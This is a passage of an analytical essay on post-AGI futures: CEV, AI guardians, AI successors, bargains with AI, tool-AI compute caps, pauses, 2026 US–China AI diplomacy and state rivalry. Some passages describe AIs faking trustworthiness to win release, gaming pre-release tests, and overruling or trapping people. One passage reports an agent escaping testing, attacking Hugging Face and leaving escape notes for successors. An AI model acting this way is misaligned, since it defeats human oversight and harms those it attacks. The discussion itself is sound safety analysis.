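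Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is to have box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. It would then act on these wishes where they agree.

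People might want something completely different if they were the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that Fred simply hates Steve, believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The Fred he hopes to become would be horrified by the murder, so helping with it would not serve his volition.

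The further an AI extrapolates a person's wishes, the less certain it can be that the result still represents that person. Yudkowsky uses three measures of this uncertainty. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself.

### More agreement to act than to stop

CEV counts the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

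The proposal also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that may not justify making people fill their lives with cheesecake today. But it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI should leave things alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of an AI that stops people from being turned into paperclips but doesn't choose their pizza toppings.

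Because strong opposition counts for so much, a small group of animal-rights activists could prevent cruelty to animals if most people cared little about it either way. The same rule might let a small group block a harmless medical treatment that offended its religion. Some of these objections would presumably disappear once the objectors knew more, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Small details of the procedure could be disastrous. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one way to combine conflicting wishes. In this method everyone negotiates, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, then everyone else can expect the lottery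 to give them

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so they would be better off giving the 1 percent every resource in the universe in return for being spared. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the lottery. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

### Safeguards against getting it wrong

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the programmers to get the method right the first time. The AI's first task would be to work out which method people would want it to use, and it could then replace itself with a different AI, a constitution, or nothing at all. He also treats the rules about agreement as provisional, since a requirement for compromise could stop people from moving to better rules. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would leave the question open and call a programmer,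 or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no before the AI starts. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be pleased that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage. A judge from today could veto real moral progress for the same kind of reason. But without a judge, people might have no chance to stop a catastrophe. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the plan needs one.

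CEV includes no method for aligning a superintelligence, so it helps only if people can already align one with a very complicated goal. Arbital therefore recommends it only for a second AI, after a simpler one with a limited task has removed the immediate danger.

If it worked, people would not be in charge in the ordinary sense, since the AI could overrule what they asked for. Yudkowsky still sees an advantage over obeying an "external god", even a kind one, because the AI's goals would come from people's own wishes. As people became wiser, their decisions would match their volitions more closely, and eventually the AI could just follow their votes. But the programmers would have enormous influence, because they would choose the starting method and whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky would begin with all living humans and let them decide whether to add chimpanzees.

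### An extrapolating AI for each person

Each person could have an AI that works out what they would want on reflection, instead of one AI doing this for all of humanity. These AIs could settle conflicts by bargaining, as Krier's agents would, or by simulating a democratic debate, an idea that *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* credits to the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Unlike an ordinary loyal agent, such an AI might refuse an order that its user would regret.

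Yudkowsky thinks giving everyone their own AI could be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point. Personal AIs would need rules for dealing with one another, and no individual's AI would have the authority to change them, so the programmers would have to get them permanently right on the first try. A collective process could later choose to give everyone their own AI, but people who started with personal AIs could not switch to a collective process. He also worries that, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might help it become something else entirely.

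The survey also objects that personal AIs cannot catch a moral mistake that everyone is making. This seems too strong, because each AI could ask how its user's moral views would change with more knowledge and better arguments. A more serious problem is that a personal AI can shape the wishes it interprets. AI delegates have the same problem, but it is harder to police when billions of people each have their own AI.

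### A reserved share of the universe

Unlike parental care and CEV, a reserved-share settlement doesn't need an AI that wants what is good for people. Under such a settlement, which the survey calls a "cosmic bargain", people would keep a limited part of the universe, perhaps the solar system, and their AI successors would get the rest. This could protect survival, welfare and self-government within the reserve, but people would give up nearly all of the long-run future.

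Whether the reserve would be large enough depends mostly on whether humanity kept growing. If people had all of the Sun's energy and increased their present energy use by 2 percent a year, they would reach the limit in about 1,500 years. Another 100 billion stars like the Sun would add only about 1,300 years, even if people could reach every star instantly. A population that stopped growing could live in the solar system for billions of years, so people who were going to stop anyway would give up much less by accepting a limit.

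An AI that could take everything would need a reason to accept such a deal. The survey lists these possible sources of leverage:

- People control AI development and could refuse to release the AI unless it agreed.
- The AI might make decisions in a way that commits it to keeping its promises.
- Both sides might do better under the deal than in a conflict.
- Other powerful agents might not trade with an AI that had broken its word.
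- People might be able to threaten mutual destruction while power was still changing hands.

Once the AI was free and secure, people would no longer control its release, and they would probably lose the ability to destroy everything. The AI would then need some other reason to keep the deal.

An AI's way of making decisions might give it a reason to keep a promise to leave people the solar system. Suppose people release an AI only if they can predict that it will keep this promise. An AI that would break it then gets nothing, while one that would keep it gets almost the whole universe. An AI therefore benefits from being the kind that keeps its word, but only if people can tell the two kinds apart. If an AI can fake trustworthiness, it gets released and can then take the solar system too.

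This leads to the survey's main objection, which is that people can't know an AI will keep the deal unless they can read its mind, and if they could read it that well, they could probably build an aligned AI instead and wouldn't need a deal. The second half is less certain, because checking one promise might be much easier than giving an AI a full set of human values, just as doctors can diagnose many diseases they can't cure. But people who could check promises that reliably could also test many AIs and keep only those that cared about people. A bargain would therefore be most useful if a powerful misaligned AI already existed and nobody could replace it.

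An AI might also spare people even if they had no leverage over it. It could keep them alive to show other powerful agents that it treats weaker parties well. More speculatively, it might respect the values of aligned superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, as a way of cooperating with them without ever making contact. In either case, people would be accepting whatever the AI offered rather than bargaining with it.

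### Whether people can live well without a say

Even a guardian that never made a mistake might give people a worse life than they could have had. On one view in the survey, making one's own decisions is part of human well-being, not just a way to get other things. Liberals add that nobody, however wise, has the right to impose their values on others. Yudkowsky shares some of this worry. He cites *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from all pain and danger but don't care about liberty, and counts that future as lost.

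A guardian that valued human freedom would limit its interference. Yudkowsky suggests that people might want it to set only a few background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn, and let them live as they liked within those rules. One rule might be that nobody ages. People would be free to choose their work, friends and religion, and to make mistakes that matter. As a society they would have much less freedom, because they could change the rules only if the guardian agreed that they really wanted to. People who mostly care about running their own lives might accept that, but those who think self-government is valuable in itself would have lost it, however well the guardian ruled.

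### A guardian nobody can check or dismiss

Hinton says people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". A column on TechCentral.ie, which quotes the remark, objects that his metaphor is sexist because it treats care as feminine. Another problem is that nobody could step in if an AI mother were cruel to humanity, as relatives, teachers, doctors and courts sometimes do when a human parent is cruel to a child. A right to leave would also be of little use if the AI could stop people from leaving.

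Tests before release might help, but an AI could recognise them and change its behaviour to pass. Hinton calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests.

CEV also makes it harder for people to contest a guardian's decisions. When an ordinary guardian ignores what people ask for, they have grounds for complaint. An AI that follows their extrapolated wishes can answer that they would agree if they knew more, but so could an AI that had misunderstood them or didn't care. Yudkowsky thinks nobody should believe a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants while Fred protests. He would let an AI go further because it could predict people far better than any politician can, but people would be unable to check whether this was true.

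### Whether the care would last

An AI guardian would probably design its own successors, and its care for people could be lost at each replacement. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing on that care intact, the chance of it lasting 100 generations would be only about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per generation, it would be about 90 percent. With a new generation every month, 100 generations would take a little over eight years. A caring AI would check its successors carefully, so the risk might fall over time. But it would have to fall quickly, because people who had given up control could not repair the damage.

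Evolution preserved maternal care in humans because neglected babies were less likely to survive and have children. Nothing similar would weed out AIs that neglected people. An AI doesn't need humans to reproduce, and looking after them would take resources it could use to copy itself. Adoptive parents show that care can extend well beyond the purpose it evolved for, which is encouraging for Hinton's idea, but they don't show that care would survive thousands of generations in which it brought no advantage.

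### Successors instead of guardians

Some people think continued human primacy is the wrong goal. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that AI will eventually take over from humanity and that people should prepare for this without fear. He reasons that humanity has no single authority that could stop it, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most power. He sees designed minds as a great new stage in the history of the universe, and he thinks people can choose to regard them as offspring and take pride in their achievements, as parents do when their children surpass them.

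Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He compares life to a flame and humanity to one torch that carries it. He cares that the flame keeps growing, so he worries that a careless race to AGI might produce a powerful machine that isn't conscious.

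Both men openly accept that humanity would give up its say in the long-run future and its share of it. They don't call for anyone to be killed, and people alive today might be well treated, but neither man treats human survival or welfare as a condition of success. Their supporters would answer that it is arbitrary to care whether a good future belongs to humans. If minds of another kind could have richer lives than ours, insisting that humans come first might look like prejudice.

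The comparison with children offers limited comfort, because children usually inherit from parents who have died, while AI successors could displace people who are still alive and want to stay. There is also no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. If people handed over the future to AIs they wrongly believed were conscious, there might be no one left to benefit from it.

Someone who is confident that AI successors deserve the future could accept the outcome of CEV. Yudkowsky argues that if a moral argument is so compelling that any open-minded person would accept it, CEV will reflect it. If the argument for successors is that compelling, humanity would make way for them because people, on reflection, wanted to. A supporter of succession who rejects that test must explain why successors should take over even if people would still object after hearing every argument for it.

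## The case for keeping AI limited and decisions with people

Futures with AI guardians, loyal agents or successors all assume that someone builds AI far more capable than people and hands most decisions to it. Some writers reject that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will adopt AI slowly enough to stay in charge of it. Others expect people to lose control unless governments ban or at least delay the most dangerous kinds of AI.

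### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They think people can and should keep control of AI, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Their argument depends on separating three stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, call them invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. The last stage is diffusion, in which people have to learn to use the product, and companies and laws have to change, before it makes much difference. A better model doesn't speed up the later stages much. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology,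 even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

An AI system can also become more capable without becoming more powerful. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on an AI system are external, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, if an AI designs a promising drug, the drug still needs volunteers for a trial and a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, an idea they consider either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

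Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most real-world tasks, as it has at chess. They predict that it won't be meaningfully better than trained human teams using simple software at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability comes from tools, including AI, as well as biology. Even if they are right that AI won't far surpass people, an AI that only equals the best forecasters could still replace them if it were much cheaper.

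In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two teams trace much of their disagreement to what happens once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

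### The record of 2026

Adoption in 2026 has mostly fitted their account. Stanford's AI Index, as cited in Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), found that 88 percent of organisations use AI. It also found that the share using AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves instead of just answering questions, is below 10 percent in nearly every business function.

Reliability may explain much of the gap. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because it has lagged behind. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a twenty-step task without error only 36 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step, that rises to 90 percent. So a small improvement could make agents useful for many more jobs at once, and adoption could speed up even though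 it has been slow so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough in capability tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if capability grows fast. This makes their view hard to refute until the effects arrive. Narayanan did offer one earlier test, according to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, saying he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

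The incidents of 2026 are more damaging to their position. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment between 11 and 13 July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly didn't know until Hugging Face publicly described the attack on 16 July. One agent had reportedly left notes for later versions, which people believe explained how to escape contained environments.

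Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. In the Hugging Face attack, the harm came from a system its developer was still testing, so the obstacles to adoption didn't apply. The attack also counts against their claim that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But Hugging Face contained the attack, and it didn't give the agents any lasting power.

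Hugging Face's defence also supports part of their case. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company had to defend itself with Chinese models because the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. The limits kept Hugging Face from relying on American models for its defence but did not stop the attacker.

### Resilience or restriction

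Kapoor and Narayanan had warned about such restrictions before July, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to prepare society to withstand harm from AI, whatever its source. For example, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and experts could test the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids. When the internet let teenagers bring down major websites, the response that worked was better software and faster repairs, rather than limits on who could own a computer.

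Some people think limiting access to AI would have serious drawbacks and could easily fail. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals catch up within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government would have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download, and perhaps control what researchers publish. This would give it great power over research, and each new technology would give it a reason to extend that power.

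Resilience needs many agencies, companies and local governments to act well, and the authors concede that the US government is bad at organising this. It also mainly defends against misuse and accidents. It would do little against gradual disempowerment, because nothing in that process looks like an attack.

If AI adoption takes decades, people have decades to adapt, but they could still lose their influence by the end. This is the main limit of the normal-technology view as an answer to what happens after AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what follows the period they describe.

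### What tool AI would forbid

The physicist Anthony Aguirre doesn't expect institutions to keep control unless governments set limits. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence (skill at mental tasks). People have all three, so a system with all three could replace them. He would bar companies from building such systems until they can show that people can control them, and would rule out superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

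Tool AI is AI that does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant can be autonomous and general without being very capable. A system that knows every science could be highly capable and general but lack autonomy, because it only answers questions. Developers could also combine several narrow systems into a larger one whose workings people can follow, and prove mathematically that its off switch works. Today they can prove such things only about fairly short programs.

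At the July 2025 workshop, Beatrice Erkers of Existential Hope presented a near-future scenario in which AI stays limited and people keep making the decisions. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the scenario as relying on coordination to limit agentic AGI.

The boundary is easier to define than to maintain. A short program can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next action, carrying out that action and feeding back the result. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others. Customers also have a reason to want agents, since a tool that needs a person at every step saves less labour.

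He argues that people would give up little by keeping AI limited. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. Researchers could use tools like it to speed up medical progress, and companies would still make large profits. Many people would lose their jobs, so he thinks governments would probably have to provide a basic income or a share of assets. But employers would still need people for a good deal of work, which would preserve the protection that Kulveit and colleagues think full automation would destroy.

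### Limits on computing power

Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would have to pay for the harm it did, even if nobody could prove carelessness, and executives could be personally responsible. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. The threat might deter a company that expects to still exist when it is sued, but no payment could make up for a catastrophe, so he also wants regulators to license powerful systems before companies build them.

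Aguirre's second rule limits computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). He would initially cap the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any developer had used by March 2025, and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A computer running at that speed would reach the total in about four months. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, but they are probably too high to prevent AGI, so his plan also needs liability and licensing.

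Enforcement would begin with the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced ones, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of them. Chips could carry a secret key with which they sign messages, and this would make several checks possible:

- An inspector can time a chip's reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres.
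- A chip can refuse to connect to any chip that isn't on an approved list, which limits the size of a cluster.
- A chip can require a fresh licence after a set amount of work, so regulators can stop a model by withholding the licence.
- A developer can produce a signed record of the code, data and computation used in training.

Several governments could share control of the licences, so that no single one could switch off everyone else's computers. Aguirre thinks that existing chips can support a first version of this system, and that regulators wouldn't need to see anyone's data.

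Here he and Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about a fact. He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, and they say AI has no such bottleneck. Each side may be right about a different period. A developer needs enormous computing power to reach a new level of capability first, but later developers need less as methods improve. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable systems, the requirement after *t* years would be

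10²⁷ / 2.5ᵗ FLOP

The table applies this to a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, a type of chip common in 2025. Aguirre very roughly equates such a cluster with 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

| Years after the cap | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time the hidden cluster would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 32 years |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 years |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 29 hours |

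The trend might not hold, and it would probably slow if researchers could no longer run large experiments. But going by the figures, inspectors could enforce a cap fairly easily at first and would have great difficulty within a decade. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring more ordinary computers under it. Aguirre acknowledges this problem and presents the plan as a way to gain time and control, not as a permanent solution.

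### What a pause is supposed to buy

A pause, unlike a ban, is meant to end. During a pause, researchers could work on alignment, governments could build institutions to share wealth and power, and workers and voters would keep their leverage for longer. Many supporters want a pause mainly because they fear a takeover by misaligned AI, but it would also help people who trust that alignment will work and worry about who will control the aligned systems.

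The practical side of a pause has begun to attract attention. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists a talk by David Krueger, "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI", for the Berkeley workshop in May 2026. A pause could work much like Aguirre's caps, with governments freezing the size of training runs, checking compliance through the chips and agreeing on what would end the freeze. Agreeing on what would end it may be the hardest part. If the condition is that alignment is solved, someone has to judge when that has happened, and companies that have waited for years will press for an early answer.

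### What governments agreed to in 2026

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

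On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the US government tightened its chip export controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using these chips through data centres abroad.

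Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not let anyone stifle superintelligence. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump also called the technology almost entirely positive and said it needs careful handling.

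The most specific result came out the next day, when Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The promise concerns people's say in decisions, the interest at the centre of this position, but it would be easy to keep in form only. An officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour has 36 seconds for each and is hardly deciding anything. Aguirre expects executives and commanders to drift into this role without being ordered to, because the AI's advice will keep proving good.

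None of these steps slows development. The two governments have agreed to warn each other about accidents while they compete to build more capable systems. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The channel could still become useful if a serious incident changes what either government wants, because officials who already exchange test results can negotiate a treaty more easily.

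The new export rule shows that the United States is willing to use chips as leverage. It also shows how a country can get around controls on where chips are located, since a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. But Washington uses this leverage to stay ahead of China, which could make China less willing to accept a monitoring system built into American hardware.

### The incentive to break an agreement

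Suppose two countries have agreed to stop, and one considers racing in secret. It gains *V* if it builds superintelligence and keeps control, and loses *L* if it loses control, which has probability *p*. Compared with keeping the agreement, racing pays only if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*, or *p* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning the race would be good, racing is worthwhile only if a government thinks the chance of losing control is below 10 percent. If two rival governments both thought the chance was higher, they would have little reason to cheat on an agreement not to race. Aguirre compares this to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers realised that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker.

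But a government may break the agreement because it mistakenly thinks the danger is low. If five countries could build superintelligence and four of them think *p* is 30 percent, the agreement fails if the fifth thinks it is 5 percent. A country that believes a rival is already racing also has less reason to hold back, since a loss of control may harm it even if it does. Each country must therefore be able to see that the others have stopped, and trust that they judge the danger roughly as it does.

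Aguirre thinks racing is a poor bet for other reasons too. The winner would have to stop everyone else from building the same thing, and nuclear-armed rivals who expected this might attack first. The risk of attack is a good argument against an open race but a weaker one against a secret race, because rivals can't attack a project they don't know about.

Companies are easier to restrain than countries because a government can make rules for all of them at once. Without such rules, a company that pauses alone loses money and talented staff to those that continue. Whether competition always disadvantages those who hold back is a broader question than whether a pause can last.

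### Whether delay changes the outcome

Delaying superintelligence helps only if something important improves faster than the danger grows. If researchers learn within five years to identify a neural network's goals, and no one has built superintelligence by then, the delay could decide whether people survive. If researchers make no progress, people get five more years and then face the same choice.

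The second case could be worse than no delay, because methods and chips might keep improving while a cap held training back. On Aguirre's figures, a system trained with 10²⁷ FLOP after a five-year freeze would be as capable as one trained with about 10²⁹ FLOP today. If governments lifted the cap all at once, capability could jump as much as it would from a hundredfold increase in computing power, and researchers would have no time to learn from the systems in between. Supporters could avoid this by raising the cap in small steps. A pause would also postpone any alignment research that requires studying more capable systems, as some may.

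The argument for delay is stronger when it comes to people's influence. Institutions change slowly for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, so extra years would help a parliament more than a laboratory. A country could use them to create public shares in AI companies or a legal right to a loyal agent. But nothing forces it to, and a government that spent those years licensing every large computer might also end up with much more power over its citizens.

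### The cost of waiting

The best argument against delay is that people will die while they wait. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that far more capable AI might help to cure. Aguirre accepts that his plan would postpone such cures and calls this "a real cost". He argues that almost everyone would still benefit in the end, whereas a mistake made in haste could kill everyone. But someone who has cancer today may die before a delayed cure arrives, and so would never benefit from it.

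How much risk must a delay remove to be worth such a cost? Suppose that superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, and that each year's delay therefore costs 30 million lives. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, a one-year delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points

A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 3.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks research could halve it in a decade should accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 2 percent should not, since even removing the whole risk would save too few lives to justify the delay.

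Assuming that superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths favours the case against waiting, because new drugs need trials and factories however quickly AI designs them, and people would still have tool AI during a delay. If tools could deliver nine-tenths of the medical benefit, a ten-year delay would have to reduce extinction risk by only about 0.4 percentage points to break even. Counting future generations would also favour waiting, because extinction would prevent them from existing. But opponents can reply that the deaths during a year's delay are certain, while nobody has shown that the delay would lower the risk by even a tenth of a point.

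## Do those in power protect people they no longer need?

A shareholder whose company refuses to pay her dividend can sue, but this helps only if a court will hear the case and the police will enforce the ruling. Someone whose basic income stops, or whose AI delegate loses its vote, is in the same position. Income schemes, wide ownership and loyal representation all depend on the state keeping its promises to people it no longer needs as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement for a May 2026 workshop in Berkeley, asks how political systems can adapt "to a world where humans are no longer necessary".

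Rulers might break such promises to benefit themselves, or to keep rival states from overtaking them. A small group that never promised anything might also seize power.

### How rivalry between states could hurt citizens

MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe develop the argument from rivalry in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). "Anarchy" here means that states have no authority above them to protect them from one another. MacInnes presented the argument at the July 2025 workshop, and Schaeffer's notes record its steps. A state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes with other states. Institutions that help states compete therefore tend to spread, even if people live worse under them. If competition is strong enough, a technology that looks harmless can lower people's welfare by giving an advantage to states that limit welfare.

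Competition could push rulers to neglect people they no longer need, even if no ruler wants to. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, and spending $20 billion on schools and clinics raises its revenue to $130 billion because healthy, educated people produce more. That leaves $110 billion for the army and everything else, so even a ruler who cares only about power will pay for schools and clinics. If AI does most of the work, the same spending might raise revenue only to $105 billion. That leaves $85 billion, while a rival that spends nothing on its people has $100 billion. The $15 billion difference is a competitive tax, meaning power that a state gives up because of what it values.

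How much this tax matters depends on how decisive a small advantage is. One simple way to model a contest gives the poorer state this chance of winning:

85ᵏ / (85ᵏ + 100ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the state that looks after its people wins 46 percent of the time, which gives it little reason to stop looking after them. If *k* is 5, it wins 31 percent of the time, and if *k* is 20, less than 4 percent. Schaeffer wrote during the talk that he couldn't tell whether it was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises do sound like platitudes, but the conclusion is a substantial claim because it holds only if *k* and the cost of looking after people are both high. Nobody knows either number for an economy run by AI.

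Selection among societies has sometimes harmed people and sometimes helped them. In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, Dafoe gives farming as a case in which the median person's health and welfare probably fell. Farmers could feed more people on the same land, so they could outnumber hunter-gatherers even if each farmer lived worse. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) partly attributes the success of sovereign territorial states to their economic reforms, such as standard weights and measures, which went along with a greater capacity to wage war. In this case, the institution that helped a state fight also made ordinary life easier, presumably for merchants among others.

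Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours suggested to Duvenaud that liberal democracy spread from about the time of the Industrial Revolution because it made countries richer and stronger, and that office work, which needs educated people, helped it spread further. If he is right, rivalry between states has favoured citizens for two centuries but could harm them once educated citizens no longer make a country stronger. Duvenaud agreed, and added that states that let people participate meaningfully would then probably be at a disadvantage.

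### How two rival states could both protect welfare

Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gave a direct rebuttal right after MacInnes's talk. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies spread when successful ones are copied, without assuming that anyone plans ahead. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes his result as an equilibrium that maintains welfare if there are only two states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says more loosely that such equilibria can emerge under certain conditions, such as when two states compete.

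Two states are a special case partly because rivalry is about relative power. If both governments in the example above spend $20 billion on their people, both have $85 billion left and are still equally strong. If both cut the spending, they would also be equal, at $100 billion each. So neither loses any security when both spend the same amount, and the only difficulty is that either might cut first.

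A simple repeated game, which is not Patell's own model, shows when two rulers would protect welfare rather than cut it to buy arms. Both make this choice each year, and their payoffs include security and some benefit from a contented population.

| | Rival protects welfare | Rival cuts welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Protect welfare | 3 | 0 |
| Cut welfare | 4 | 1 |

In a single year, cutting is better whatever the rival does. But suppose each ruler protects welfare until the other cuts it, and then cuts it forever. A ruler who cheats gets 4 once and 1 a year from then on, instead of 3 a year. If the rivalry has a chance *d* of continuing after each year, protecting welfare is at least as good as cheating when

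3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/3. Most rivalries between major powers easily meet this condition.

The condition becomes harder to meet if cheating might win the whole contest. Let *d* be 0.95, and let *q* be the chance that a one-year lead brings permanent victory, after which the winner gets 4 a year. Protecting welfare is then worth 60 in total and cheating is worth 23 + 57*q*, so cheating is the better choice only if *q* is above about 65 percent. A year's extra spending almost never decides a rivalry fought with ordinary weapons, but it might during an intelligence explosion, when this equilibrium would be least reliable.

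The result also assumes that rulers get something out of their citizens' welfare. If they don't care whether people live well, they are equally well off whether both states protect welfare or both cut it, and even a small chance of victory is a reason to cheat. A contented population is useful to a ruler today because it works and doesn't revolt. If machines did the work and stopped revolts, rulers would need some other reason to care about people.

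### Whether more states would upset the balance

A third state that spent nothing on its people would gain an advantage over the other two. If they responded by cutting welfare too, people in all three countries would suffer because one government cheated. The more states there are, the more likely it is that at least one will cheat. If each government has a 5 percent chance of turning against its citizens in a given decade, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent with two states, 40 percent with ten and 92 percent with fifty.

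However, instead of copying the cheat, the others could defend one another or refuse to trade with it. Two states with $85 billion each have $170 billion together, against the cheat's $100 billion, and nine such states would have $765 billion. The two-state result could therefore hold with more states if those that protect welfare can act together, but it would probably fail if each faces the cheat alone.

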